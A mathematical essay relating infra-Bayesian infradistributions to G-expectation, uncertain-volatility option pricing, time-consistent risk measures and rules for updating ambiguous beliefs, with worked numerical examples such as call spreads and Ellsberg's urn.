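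If the seller priced the two calls separately, they would charge 13.96 for the call at 90, using a volatility of 20, and subtract 0.83 for the call at 110, using a volatility of 10, for a total of about 13.12. This is too much, because the volatility can't be 20 and 10 at the same moment.

With several stocks, the correlations between them may be uncertain too. For two stocks, Abbas-Turki and colleagues note that the worst correlation is always at one of its bounds, while the worst volatilities need not be. For more stocks, they train a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose the worst volatilities and correlations. *A posteriori error bounds for the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026) also covers this version with many stocks.

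### From one date to whole paths

Let B_t be the change in the price up to time t. For a payoff φ(B_t) that depends on the price change at a single date, the G-expectation Ê[φ(B_t)] is the value of the equation's solution at time t and starting point 0.

Peng applies his definition of independence backward in time to payoffs that depend on several dates. For a payoff φ(B₁, B₂ − B₁), we first hold the first-year change fixed at x and let ψ(x) be the G-expectation of φ(x, B₂ − B₁). The value of the payoff is then Ê[ψ(B₁)]. With more dates, we repeat this step from the last date back to the first.

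A contract that pays the size of the second year's change minus the size of the first year's, |B₂ − B₁| − |B₁|, is worth zero under any constant volatility. In the recursion, the second year contributes 0.798 × 20 = 15.96, so ψ(x) = 15.96 − |x|. This is concave, so the first year uses the lower volatility, and the G-expectation is 15.96 − 7.98 = 7.98.

The process B is G-Brownian motion. *On the Representation Theorem of G-Expectations and Paths of G-Brownian Motion* (2009) defines it by its increments. Each increment is independent, in Peng's sense, of everything before it, and increments over equal lengths of time have the same distribution. Denis, Hu and Peng (2008) note in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation* that the increments don't have to be assumed G-normal, because G-normality follows if Ê[|B_t|⁴] is at most a constant times t².

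The last step extends Ê to payoffs that depend on the whole path, such as the highest price of the year, capped at some level. We define the distance between payoffs X and Y as Ê(|X − Y|). Since Ê(X) and Ê(Y) differ by at most this distance, any limit of payoffs that depend on finitely many dates has a well-defined value. Denis and colleagues show that these limits include every bounded continuous function of the path.

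They also show that any other payoff X is a limit exactly when it meets two conditions. First, X must be quasi-continuous, which means that, for any ε > 0, it is continuous once we remove some open set of paths with upper probability below ε. Second, the G-expectation of |X| restricted to |X| > n must tend to zero as n grows, so that large values contribute little.

The same extension works for other sets of distributions, but how much it adds depends on the set. It gives all integrable functions for a single distribution. Denis and colleagues find that it adds nothing to the continuous functions when the set consists of all point masses on the interval from 0 to 1. Any crisp infradistribution could use this extension as a compromise between continuous payoffs, which can't represent some bets, and all measurable ones.

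### Uncertain drift and g-expectation

Peng had earlier introduced g-expectation, with a small g, which keeps one reference probability. Under that probability, let W be an ordinary Brownian motion and X a payoff at time T. The g-expectation of X is the starting value Y₀ of the solution to

Y_t = X + ∫ g(Z_s) ds − ∫ Z_s dW_s, with both integrals from t to T.

This is a backward stochastic differential equation. It is called "backward" because we are given the final value Y_T = X and solve for the earlier values. The unknown Z acts as a hedge.

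If g(z) = κ|z|, then Y₀ is the highest expected payoff when W may have any drift between −κ and κ. For a payoff that depends only on the final value of W, the equation becomes ∂u/∂t = ½u_xx + κ|u_x|. The worst drift therefore depends on the slope of u, while the worst volatility in G-expectation depends on the curvature of u.

Other choices of g give penalties. For example, if g(z) = θz²/2, then Itô's formula gives Y₀ = (1/θ) log E[exp(θX)], the entropic risk measure applied to a loss X.

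Events that are impossible under one bounded drift are impossible under all of them. An observer who sees a path for one year therefore can't be certain whether W had a drift, and one probability can serve as the reference. Peng describes G-expectation as more intrinsic, since it can't be based on a given probability space.

### Why volatility leaves no reference probability

Volatility, unlike drift, can be measured from a single path. The squared price changes over 10,000 equal intervals of the year add up to about 100 if the volatility is 10, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and to about 400 if it is 20, with a standard deviation of 5.7. As the intervals shrink, the sum converges to the realised variance, which is exactly 100 in the first case and 400 in the second.

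The distributions of paths for two different constant volatilities are therefore mutually singular, meaning each gives probability one to an event that has probability zero under the other. No single reference probability can cover all the volatilities between 10 and 20, for the same reason as with the coin of unknown bias, except that realised variance replaces the long-run frequency of heads.

Without a reference probability, "almost surely" has no single meaning, so mathematicians instead say that a statement holds "quasi-surely" if it has probability one under every distribution in the set. The realised variance over the year quasi-surely lies between 100 and 400. It equals 225 almost surely under a constant volatility of 15, but not quasi-surely.

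Cohen explains why familiar theorems can fail here. Under each distribution, a conditional expectation is unique only up to an event of probability zero. With uncountably many mutually singular distributions, the union of these exceptional events may not be negligible, and the supremum of the conditional expectations may not be measurable.

Bion-Nadal and Kervarec prove that every G-expectation is the supremum of expected values over countably many distributions, all of which have densities with respect to one probability P. The full set of distributions still has no reference probability, because the countable set approximates the others only on continuous payoffs, and some of the others are singular with respect to P. An infradistribution is defined only on bounded continuous payoffs, so it gives the same values with the countable set as with the full one.

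### The theorem of Denis, Hu and Peng

So far, the G-expectation is defined by a differential equation and a recursion. Denis and colleagues prove that it is an upper expectation over a set of ordinary probability distributions on paths.

The proof starts with an ordinary Brownian motion W and a volatility rule θ, which chooses a volatility between σ̲ and σ̄ at each moment from what has happened so far. The path B_t = ∫ θ_s dW_s then has distribution P_θ. For a payoff that depends on the path at one date, let v be the highest expected value over all rules. An optimal rule must also be optimal from every later moment onwards, so v satisfies the same equation as u. The equation has only one solution of the required kind, so v and u are equal. Repeating the argument date by date extends the result to payoffs that depend on the path at finitely many dates.

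To reach whole paths, they show that the distributions P_θ are tight. Itô's formula gives

E[|B_t − B_s|⁴] ≤ 3σ̄⁴(t − s)²

for every rule θ. By a criterion of Kolmogorov's, a bound of this kind limits how fast the paths can move under all the rules at once, which is enough for tightness. Adding the limits of the P_θ gives a weakly compact set of distributions, and Ê(X) is the largest expected value of X over this set for every bounded continuous X.

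### The lower G-expectation is a crisp infradistribution

The rest follows from the definitions. The continuous paths that start at 0 form a Polish space under uniform convergence on bounded time intervals. For each bounded continuous payoff f, let h(f) = −Ê(−f), which is the lowest expected value of f over the compact set of distributions.

A lower expectation over a set of distributions meets every condition for a crisp infradistribution except possibly compact almost-support, which follows from tightness. So h is a crisp infradistribution under the 2020 definition, and it also meets the revised definition's weaker continuity condition. Its credal set is the closed convex hull of the distributions P_θ.

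h is an infradistribution only if volatility has an upper bound. Without one, no compact set of paths would contain most of the probability under every rule. The lower bound can be zero.

The call spread is bounded, so h gives its value directly, as 8.31. The call is unbounded, but h still determines its value. Capping the call's payoff makes it bounded, so h gives the value of every capped call, and these values increase to 7.98 as the cap rises. More generally, bounded continuous payoffs come arbitrarily close to every payoff that G-expectation can value, so h determines all of Ê.

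A g-expectation with g(z) = κ|z| gives a crisp infradistribution on paths up to time T in the same way. Every distribution in its set has a density whose second moment under the reference distribution is at most exp(κ²T). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an event with probability p under the reference distribution has probability at most exp(κ²T/2)√p under every distribution in the set, so the set is tight.

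### Products in discrete time

If an agent sees the price only once a year, this belief can be built with existing infra-Bayesian tools. Let K be the lower expectation of one year's price change. Peng's recursion over finitely many dates is then the direct product of copies of K, with the signs reversed. The proofs are also similar. *lbit proofs 3 propositions 19 22*, from the 2020 sequence, shows that the inner value of a semidirect product is a bounded continuous function, so the outer infradistribution can evaluate it. In Peng's recursion, the inner value ψ is bounded and Lipschitz, so the outer expectation can evaluate it.

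Appel and Kosoy's infinite semidirect product applies to infinitely many years because K is C-additive. Much of the work in *Proofs Theorem 1* is finding compact almost-supports that suit all starting points in a compact set. This is simple for yearly price changes, because we can choose an interval for each year so that the change falls outside it with upper probability at most ε/2 in the first year, ε/4 in the second, and so on. All the changes then lie in their intervals with probability at least 1 − ε, and the set of such sequences is compact.

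Continuous time adds two requirements. The first is that the paths must be continuous. A product of intervals, one for each point in time, also contains paths that jump everywhere, so Denis and colleagues need the bound on fourth moments.

The beliefs for different lengths of time must also agree. A year's belief has to equal the product of two half-year beliefs, or the answer depends on how finely we divide time. The belief "the change is normal with a fixed volatility between 10 and 20" doesn't meet this requirement. The table shows the seller's price of the call spread when the volatility can change only at the start of each period. The middle value comes from numerical integration.

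| When the volatility can change | Seller's price |
|---|---|
| Only at the start of the year | 10.00 |
| Also after six months | 10.79 |
| At any time | 11.69 |

The G-heat equation passes the test, since solving it for half a year and then for another half gives the same result as solving it for a year. For the version with percentage volatilities, Abbas-Turki and colleagues bound the error from dividing time into N periods. If the payoff is Lipschitz and bounded below, the price with N periods is never too high and is too low by at most a constant times N^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many periods.

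### What the stochastic calculus adds

The main infra-Bayesian results concern agents that act and observe in discrete steps, and they have no counterpart to the calculus that Peng developed for G-Brownian motion. Its basic object is the integral ∫ Z_t dB_t, the gain from holding Z_t shares at each moment. Peng uses it to solve stochastic differential equations by the same successive approximations as in the classical theory. His version of Itô's formula for a smooth function φ is

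φ(B_T) = φ(0) + ∫ φ′(B_t) dB_t + ½ ∫ φ″(B_t) d⟨B⟩_t,

where ⟨B⟩_t is the realised variance up to time t. In the classical formula, ⟨B⟩ grows at a known rate. Here its rate can be anything between σ̲² and σ̄², and Peng points out that ⟨B⟩ itself has independent and stationary increments. For φ(x) = x², the formula gives B_T² = 2∫ B_t dB_t + ⟨B⟩_T. A trader who is owed B_T² can therefore sell 2B_t shares at each moment and be left with exactly the realised variance.

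The classical martingale representation theorem says that, for an ordinary Brownian motion, every payoff with a finite second moment is its expected value plus the gain from some trading strategy. With uncertain volatility there is an extra term:

X = Ê(X) + ∫ Z_t dB_t − K_T,

where K starts at zero and never decreases. For a payoff at a single date with a smooth enough solution u, this follows from Itô's formula with Z = u_x, and K_T is the seller's total surplus from hedging. In the call spread, K stays at zero only if the volatility is 20 below 103.33 and 10 above. If the volatility is constant at any level between the bounds, the seller's average surplus is 11.69 − 10 = 1.69. The extra term vanishes quasi-surely exactly when the upper and lower expectations of X are equal, which means that trading can reproduce X perfectly.

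Part of this holds in discrete time. For any product of crisp beliefs, we can write a payoff as its upper expectation plus a sum of changes in value, one for each step, where each change has upper expectation zero given the past. But these changes don't generally split into a trading gain and a surplus. In continuous time, Itô's formula leaves only a term in dB and a term in d⟨B⟩ over a very short interval. A discrete step can have many possible outcomes, and a trading gain proportional to the price change can't match an arbitrary function of them.

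## Is the infra-Bayesian way of updating new?

G-expectation is computed backward from the last date, so it doesn't require revising beliefs. An agent that moves forward in time needs a rule for turning its old belief into a new one after an observation. For a single distribution, this is Bayes' rule. For a set of distributions there are several candidates, and most of them can lead the agent to reverse a choice it made in advance, but the infra-Bayesian rule can't. By 1993, economists had already published the ranking of payoffs that this rule produces, but they didn't have a-measures to represent the result.

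### The update rule

Suppose an agent learns that the outcome lies in an event E. From now on only payoffs on E matter, but the old belief h values payoffs on all outcomes. Appel and Kosoy fill the gap with an off-event payoff g, which is what the agent would have received in the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. Write [f, g] for the payoff that equals f on E and g elsewhere. The updated belief is

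h′(f) = (h[f, g] − h[0, g]) / (h[1, g] − h[0, g]).

The subtraction and the division restore the normalisation h′(0) = 0 and h′(1) = 1. Neither h[0, g] nor the denominator depends on f, so h′(f) ranks payoffs in the same order as h[f, g]. If the agent preferred [f₁, g] to [f₂, g] before the observation, it therefore prefers f₁ to f₂ afterwards. This is almost true by definition, but it requires g to be the payoff the agent's plan would have given if the event had not occurred.

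For a single distribution μ, the difference μ[f, g] − μ[0, g] is the part of the expected payoff that comes from E, whatever g is, so the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. With a set of distributions, g matters because it helps determine which distribution is the worst case.

For a crisp belief, the denominator is the lowest probability of E when g = 0 and the highest probability of E when g = 1. If the denominator is zero, the update is undefined, as Bayes' rule is for an event of probability zero.

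Appel and Kosoy also allow noisy observations. If L(x) is the probability that outcome x would produce the observation, they replace [f, g] with Lf + (1 − L)g. Observing an event E is the special case where L is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere.

### One observation, four updates

Take three outcomes and two distributions, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The agent learns that the outcome is one of the first two. A bet f pays 1 on the first outcome and nothing on the second.

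The obvious approach is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The first outcome then has probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 under P and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 under Q, so the bet is worth 0.5. Another approach is to keep only the distribution under which the observation was most likely. E had probability 0.8 under P and 0.4 under Q, so this approach keeps P and the bet is worth 0.625.

For the infra-Bayesian update with g = 0, h[f, 0] = 0.2 and h[1, 0] = 0.4, so the bet is worth 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. With g = 1, h[f, 1] = 0.7 and h[0, 1] = 0.2, so the bet is worth (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.625.

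Now suppose the agent gets 1 if the third outcome happens. For the first two outcomes, it can choose in advance between the bet and a sure 0.55. Before updating, the bet is worth 0.70 and the sure amount 0.64, so the agent plans to take the bet. After separate updating, the bet is worth 0.5, so the agent switches to the sure 0.55.

The reversal happens because the worst-case distribution changes. Before updating, P is the worst distribution for the bet, because Q makes the third outcome, which pays 1, more likely. Updating P and Q separately removes the third outcome from the calculation, so Q becomes the worst. The update with g = 1 keeps Q's higher expected payoff from the third outcome in the constant b.

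In general, the agent updates an a-measure (m, b), where m = λμ, in two steps. First, it keeps the part of m on E and adds to b the integral of g against m outside E. Then it subtracts h[0, g] from the constant and divides both the measure and the constant by h[1, g] − h[0, g].

| Distribution before | After, with g = 0 | After, with g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | weights (1.25, 0.75), b = 0 | weights (0.625, 0.375), b = 0 |
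| Q = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | weights (0.5, 0.5), b = 0 | weights (0.25, 0.25), b = 0.5 |

Applying these evaluators to other payoffs shows how far the four updates differ.

| Payoff on the first two outcomes | Separate updating | Likeliest distribution only | g = 0 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the first | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 on the second | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| sure −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
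| sure 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Separate updating and the update with g = 0 agree on the first bet but not the second. The last two rows show that the infra-Bayesian updates are no longer coherent, though the original belief was. The update with g = 0 is homogeneous but values a sure loss at twice its size. The update with g = 1 is cohomogeneous and values a sure 2 at only 1.5. The distributions in the original belief gave E different probabilities, and the update turns this difference into a difference in λ. If every distribution gives E the same probability and g is constant, the infra-Bayesian update and separate updating give the same result.

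### Conditional risk measures and recursion

A bank also has to revise its capital as news arrives. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2010) surveys how financial mathematicians handle this. They use a conditional risk measure for each date, which gives the capital requirement as a function of what the bank knows by then. The usual axioms hold at each date, but one is strengthened so that any amount already known at that date counts as cash.

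In terms of lower expectations, let h be today's valuation and h₁ tomorrow's. The value h₁(f) depends on tomorrow's news, so seen from today it is itself a payoff. The valuations are time-consistent if a payoff that is at least as good as another tomorrow, whatever the news, is at least as good today. Acciaio and Penner show that this is equivalent to the recursion

h(f) = h(h₁(f)).

Time consistency implies the recursion because f and the payoff h₁(f) are equally good tomorrow in every case. By tomorrow the amount h₁(f) is known, so it is worth exactly h₁(f), which is also the value of f then. Time consistency therefore makes the two payoffs equally good today, which is the recursion. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) notes that Föllmer and Penner related the recursion to Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming.

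Separate updating fails this test in the example. When the bet pays 1 on the third outcome, it will be worth 0.5 tomorrow if E happens and 1 otherwise. Today's value of that payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60, but the direct value of the bet is 0.70.

Average value at risk fails too. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice, with the first toss tomorrow, and the level is 0.8 both today and tomorrow. A ticket pays 1 for two heads, and a contract pays 0.37 if the first toss lands heads. After the first toss, the ticket will be worth 0.375 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, so it will be worth at least as much as the contract either way. Today, however, the contract is worth 0.37 × 0.375 ≈ 0.139 and the ticket only 0.0625, because the worst 80 per cent of outcomes include just 5 of the 25 percentage points of probability on which the ticket pays.

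Some regulators may accept less than full time consistency. Acciaio and Penner discuss rejection consistency, under which today's capital requirement is never below the capital needed to cover tomorrow's requirement. The two-toss ticket meets this condition, since its value of 0.0625 is more cautious than the recursive 0.141. Updating each distribution in a set separately never gives a value below the recursive one, because each distribution μ values f at the average of its own conditional expectations, and these are never below the worst cases h₁(f). So h(f) ≥ h(h₁(f)), and separate updating can satisfy rejection consistency only when the recursion holds exactly.

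Acciaio and Penner also prove that, for a time-consistent risk measure, a distribution that is the worst case for a position today remains the worst case for it at every later date. Time consistency therefore rules out the switch from P to Q.

### Rectangular sets are semidirect products

For coherent measures, the recursion restricts which sets of distributions an agent may use. The set must contain every distribution that combines the probability of E from one member, the conditional probabilities inside E from a second and the conditional probabilities outside E from a third. Delbaen called sets with this property m-stable, for "multiplicatively stable", and Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider called them rectangular.

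*On representing claims for coherent risk measures* (2007) credits Delbaen with proving that m-stability is equivalent to time consistency. *On decomposing risk in a financial-intermediate market and reserving* states that separate updating is time-consistent if and only if the closed convex hull of the set is m-stable, where the set itself need not be closed or convex.

The hull of P and Q is not m-stable. P gives E probability 0.8 and the first outcome probability 0.625 conditional on E, while Q gives 0.4 and 0.5. Pairing each distribution's probability of E with the other's conditional probability produces two distributions outside the hull, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.15, 0.6). The convex hull of all four consists of every distribution that gives E a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 and the first outcome a conditional probability between 0.5 and 0.625.

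With the larger set, the bet is worth 0.60 in advance when the third outcome pays 1, and the sure 0.55 is still worth 0.64, so the agent now plans to take the sure amount. It still takes it after separate updating. The reversal disappears because the agent started with a different belief.

These sets are the crisp semidirect products. Each outcome can be written as a pair (x, y), where x is tomorrow's news and y is everything else. Let h₀ be the belief about x, and let K(x) be the belief about y after the news x. By the recursion, h applies K(x) to the payoff for each x and then h₀ to the results, so h is the semidirect product h₀ ⋉ K. Conversely, any semidirect product of crisp beliefs satisfies the recursion, because each K(x) leaves constants unchanged. The product's set contains every distribution that combines a member of the set for h₀ with a separately chosen member of the set for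 each K(x), as m-stability requires.

Peng's independence is therefore time-consistent by construction, and so is the recursion behind G-expectation. The belief that a coin has a single unknown bias is not time-consistent, because combining the first toss's probability under one bias with later conditional probabilities under others produces Peng's independent tosses instead.

*Dynamic risk measuring under model uncertainty* (2010) comes closest to the infra-Bayesian setting. It works with bounded continuous payoffs and allows sets of distributions with no single reference distribution. In this setting, a stable, convex and weakly compact set still gives a time-consistent dynamic risk measure.

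On a rectangular set, the infra-Bayesian update ranks payoffs in the same way as separate updating, whatever g is. Let k(f) be the worst conditional expectation of f on E, and let c be the worst conditional expectation of g outside E. Then h[f, g] is the minimum of e·k(f) + (1 − e)c over the possible probabilities e of E. If all these probabilities are positive, the minimum rises with k(f). The choice of g can still affect the values the update assigns to payoffs. For example, with the enlarged set and g = 0, a sure −1 is still worth −2.

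### Penalties over time

A convex risk measure also has penalties, and time consistency restricts how they build up. Let α(μ) be the penalty on μ today, α₀(μ) the part of it for what μ implies about tomorrow's news, and α₁(μ) the penalty that will apply tomorrow. The cocycle condition is

α(μ) = α₀(μ) + the expected value of α₁(μ) under μ.

*Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Processes, Cadlag Modification* traces the cocycle condition to a paper by Jocelyne Bion-Nadal, who proved that it is equivalent to time consistency for risk measures continuous from below. Föllmer and Penner then proved the equivalence in discrete time for risk measures continuous from above, under an extra assumption that Acciaio and Penner's version doesn't need. *Time consistent convex Feller processes* (2012) describes the main method of construction, which is to take a stable set of distributions and define a penalty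 on it that satisfies the cocycle condition.

We can derive the condition from a-measures. Suppose the first stage of a semidirect product uses the a-measure (μ₀, b₀) and the second stage uses (μₓ, bₓ) after the news x. The value of f is then

μ₀(x ↦ μₓ(f) + bₓ) + b₀ = μ(f) + b₀ + μ₀(bₓ),

where μ is the combined distribution. The total constant is today's constant plus the average of tomorrow's, as the cocycle condition requires.

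Relative entropy adds up in this way, so the entropic measure with a fixed θ is time-consistent. The coherent version is not, because it puts a fixed limit on relative entropy. If a coin is tossed twice, one distribution can reach the limit on the first toss and another can reach it on the second, but combining the first toss of one with the second toss of the other gives twice the limit.

Acciaio and Penner split today's penalty into the expected sum of all later one-step penalties and a remainder, which may be positive when there is no last date. Acciaio and colleagues interpret such remainders as bubbles and show that they can prevent the capital requirement from eventually covering the actual loss.

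The cocycle condition assumes λ = 1. *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures* (Ferrari, Laeven and colleagues, 2026) extends it to cash-subadditive measures, where λ can be anything from 0 to 1. This is difficult because different discount factors for each period can multiply to the same total mass. Suppose the discount factor for each of two years can be anything from 0.95 to 1 without a penalty, and can't be lower. A total factor of 0.92 then needs no penalty, because it equals about 0.95 × 0.968. But the classical condition would assign the whole discount to the first year, which would make the penalty infinite.

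Ferrari and colleagues therefore take the lowest total penalty over all ways of splitting the measure between the two periods, with the second penalty weighted by the mass that remains after the first. They prove that, under continuity from below, this "infimal cocycle property" is equivalent to time consistency. Calculating with a-measures gives the same formula. If the first stage uses (m₀, b₀), the total constant is b₀ + m₀(bₓ), and a minimal point has the lowest such total for its measure. On a finite space, their theorem thus determines which 1-Lipschitz infradistributions are semidirect products of given first-stage and second-stage beliefs.

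### What a rectangular belief leaves out

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives an example of what an agent loses by using only rectangular sets. An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A person learns whether the ball drawn is yellow before choosing between a bet on black and a bet on red. A yellow ball pays nothing in one version of the problem and 1 in the other, whichever bet the person chose.

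According to Daniel Ellsberg, people typically want to bet on black in the first problem and on red in the second. In the first, black has a known probability of 1/3. In the second, a bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has a known probability of 2/3. Hanany and Klibanoff represent this with a set of distributions in which black has probability 1/3 and red has any probability from 1/4 to 5/12.

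After the person learns that the ball isn't yellow, the two problems look identical. Any rule that ignores what a yellow ball would have paid must give the same bet in both, which reverses one of the plans. Economists call the principle of ignoring such payoffs consequentialism. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying the infra-Bayesian formula to this set.

| | Bet on black | Bet on red |
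|---|---|---|
| In advance, yellow pays 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| In advance, yellow pays 1 | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| Not yellow, separate updating | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| Not yellow, g = 0 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| Not yellow, g = 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 |

Separate updating recommends black in both problems, while the infra-Bayesian update follows the original plan in each.

The person could instead enlarge the set until it is rectangular. The probability of black would then range from 0.259 to 0.429, as if the urn might hold anywhere from 31 to 51 black balls. The person would have to give up the one thing they know about the urn and would plan to bet on black in both problems.

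So an agent that never wants to reverse its plans has two options. It can restrict its beliefs to rectangular sets, for which g doesn't affect the ranking, or it can keep its beliefs and let the update depend on g. Epstein and Schneider took the first option, as did researchers in finance. A bank knows in advance when its reports are due, so it can choose a belief that suits those dates. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that rectangularity covers only observations planned for in this way, and that the event "not yellow" isn't such an observation for the original set.

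### Earlier rules that depend on g

Appel and Kosoy took the second option in 2020, but economists had already done so. Hanany and Klibanoff describe a rule that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler used in 1992, which gives the infra-Bayesian ranking. If a person chose the act g and then learns that E has happened, they prefer f₁ to f₂ exactly when they preferred [f₁, g] to [f₂, g] in advance.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, studied a family of such rules for people whose probabilities for events need not add up. Each rule fixes one act for the outcomes that the observation rules out, and compares payoffs on E by combining them with that act. If the fixed act always gives the best prize, the result is the Dempster–Shafer rule from the theory of belief functions. For a lower probability v, an event B inside E, and Eᶜ as the complement of E, that rule is

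v(B given E) = (v(B ∪ Eᶜ) − v(Eᶜ)) / (1 − v(Eᶜ)).

The infra-Bayesian formula turns into this one when g = 1 and f is a bet that pays 1 on B.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed that, for people whom both theories can describe, this rule amounts to keeping only the most likely distributions. Both methods gave 0.625 in the worked example, but they can differ for other sets. If Q is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) instead, P is still the most likely distribution and the bet's value under it is still 0.625, but its value under the update with g = 1 is 0.25. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) gives axioms for separate updating.

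The update with g = 1 also gives a rule from possibility theory, where a function π assigns each value θ of an unknown parameter a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and the largest degree assigned is 1. Under this rule, the new possibility of θ is π(θ)L(θ) divided by the largest value of this product over all θ, where L is the likelihood. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) derives the rule from an information-conservation principle and also from a set of axioms.

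Their paper does not make the connection with infradistributions, but it can be derived in a few steps. Suppose there are finitely many parameter values, and each θ is represented by an a-measure that puts mass π(θ) on θ and has the constant 1 − π(θ). With g = 1, the update multiplies the mass by L(θ) and raises the constant to 1 − π(θ)L(θ). If M is the largest value of π(θ)L(θ), normalisation subtracts 1 − M from the constant, then divides both the mass and the constant by M. The new mass is π(θ)L(θ)/M, and the new constant is still 1 minus the mass.

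Hanany and Klibanoff instead update only some of the original distributions, because they wanted the person to still have an ordinary set of distributions after the observation. Which ones they update depends on the event, the act the person chose and the other acts available. In the urn example, the largest set their method allows gives black a probability between 1/2 and 4/7 when yellow pays nothing, and between 4/9 and 1/2 when yellow pays 1.

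They guarantee only that the act chosen in advance remains optimal among the available acts that match its payoffs when the event does not occur. Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009) extended the approach to other models, including variational preferences, the counterpart of convex risk measures. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gave algorithms for this kind of updating.

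### What a-measures add

Appel and Kosoy's ranking rule was therefore not new. They went further than this earlier work because updating an infradistribution gives another infradistribution, for any bounded continuous g, as long as the denominator is positive. The agent can store the result as a set of a-measures and update it again.

Hanany and Klibanoff's results show why this needs more than sets of distributions. They prove that if the updated belief must be a set of distributions, no rule can preserve every ranking among the available acts. They also prove that any such rule that keeps just the chosen act optimal must depend on which other acts were available.

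In their counterexample, a yellow ball pays 1, and the person chooses payments a on black and b on red with 4a + 3b ≤ 29. The bet that pays 5 on black and 3 on red is optimal in advance. It remains optimal after updating to an ordinary set of distributions only if the lowest probability of black in that set is exactly 4/7. Two other bets, one paying 6.75 on black and nothing on red and the other paying 4 on black and 3 on red, were equally good in advance, but under such a set the first is worth 3.86 and the second 3.57.

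The infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 values both bets at 3. Before the observation, the worst case changed when the payment on red crossed the payment on yellow. With an ordinary set of distributions on black and red, the worst case can change only where the payments on black and red are equal. The constant b in an a-measure lets the worst case change where the payment on red equals 1, even though yellow is no longer possible.

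With g = 1, the updated agent oddly prefers to bet on red if the prize is 1, but on black if the prize is 3. This violates Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, which require that the event a person prefers to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved in 1993 that preferences can't show Ellsberg's pattern if they satisfy all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, both before and after an update by Machina and Schmeidler's rule. Their theorem doesn't apply to the infra-Bayesian agent, because its updated preferences break one of those axioms.

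Appel and Kosoy also prove a version of Bayes' rule for an agent with a prior over several infradistributions. The agent updates each infradistribution separately and multiplies its weight by the denominator from its update, h[1, g] − h[0, g]. For an ordinary distribution, this denominator is the probability of the observation. In general, it measures how much the agent can gain or lose on E according to that infradistribution.

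Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the set containing P and Q and to the single distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The single distribution gives the observation probability 0.6. For the set, the denominator is 0.4 if g = 0, and the set's weight falls to 40 per cent after the observation. If g = 1, the denominator is 0.8 and the weight rises to 57 per cent. The weight the agent gives each hypothesis therefore depends on what it would have earned if it had observed something else.

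## Does an infradistribution describe the world or an attitude to risk?

The weight an infra-Bayesian agent gives a hypothesis, unlike an ordinary Bayesian's probability for it, can depend on what the agent stands to earn. This makes an infradistribution look less like a description of the world. The same doubt arises before any updating, even for a crisp belief about one coin.

Suppose a cautious person knows that a coin is fair and values each payoff by its average over the worst 80 per cent of outcomes. Another person knows only that the probability of heads lies between 0.375 and 0.625, and values each payoff by its lowest expected value over that interval. The first person's rule is average value at risk at level 0.8, which has exactly this interval as its credal set, so the two people agree on the value of every payoff on the coin. For example, both value a ticket that pays 1 on heads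 at 0.375. The same interval represents the first person's caution about known odds and the second person's ignorance of the odds.

### Law invariance and Kusuoka's theorem

The first person's valuation depends only on the payoff's distribution under one fixed probability P. Financial mathematicians call a risk measure with this property law-invariant. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2012) defines the term to mean that any two payoffs with the same distribution under P have the same risk. Decision theorists call the corresponding property of preferences probabilistic sophistication.

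Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that averages over the worst outcomes are the building blocks of every law-invariant coherent risk measure. Let A_α(f) be the average of f over the worst share α of outcomes, so that A₁(f) is the expected value and A₀(f) is the worst payoff. If P has no atoms, meaning that we can split any event into parts of any smaller probability, then

h(f) = inf ∫ A_α(f) dm(α) over all m in M,

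where M is a set of probability distributions over the levels α from 0 to 1.

The theorem comes from a symmetry. Pichler and Shapiro note that the set of densities representing such a measure doesn't change when we rearrange the outcomes in a way that preserves P. So the set contains every rearrangement of each of its densities, and the worst of these for a payoff f is one that falls as f rises. Any such density is a mixture of densities that equal 1/α on the worst share α of outcomes and zero elsewhere, which are the ones that give A_α. For example, a density of 1.5 on the worse half and 0.5 on the better half is an equal mixture of the constant 1 and a density of 2 on the worse half. Under this density, the expected value of f is half its expected value under P plus half its average over the worse half.

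Different sets M can give the same h, but Pichler and Shapiro prove that one closed set lies inside all the other closed ones.

The result can fail without the condition on atoms. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.4, no two different payoffs on it have the same distribution, so every coherent risk measure on that coin is law-invariant. One such measure depends only on the payoff on heads, and that measure is not a mixture of the A_α.

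### The exchange on risk aversion

In a comment on the introduction to the 2020 sequence, Kosoy wrote that Legendre–Fenchel duality lets us think of infradistributions as concave expectation functionals, and that this seems a fairly general way to add risk aversion to decision theory. She had already told Filan (2021) that we can intuitively think of concavity as a way of making risk-averse decisions.

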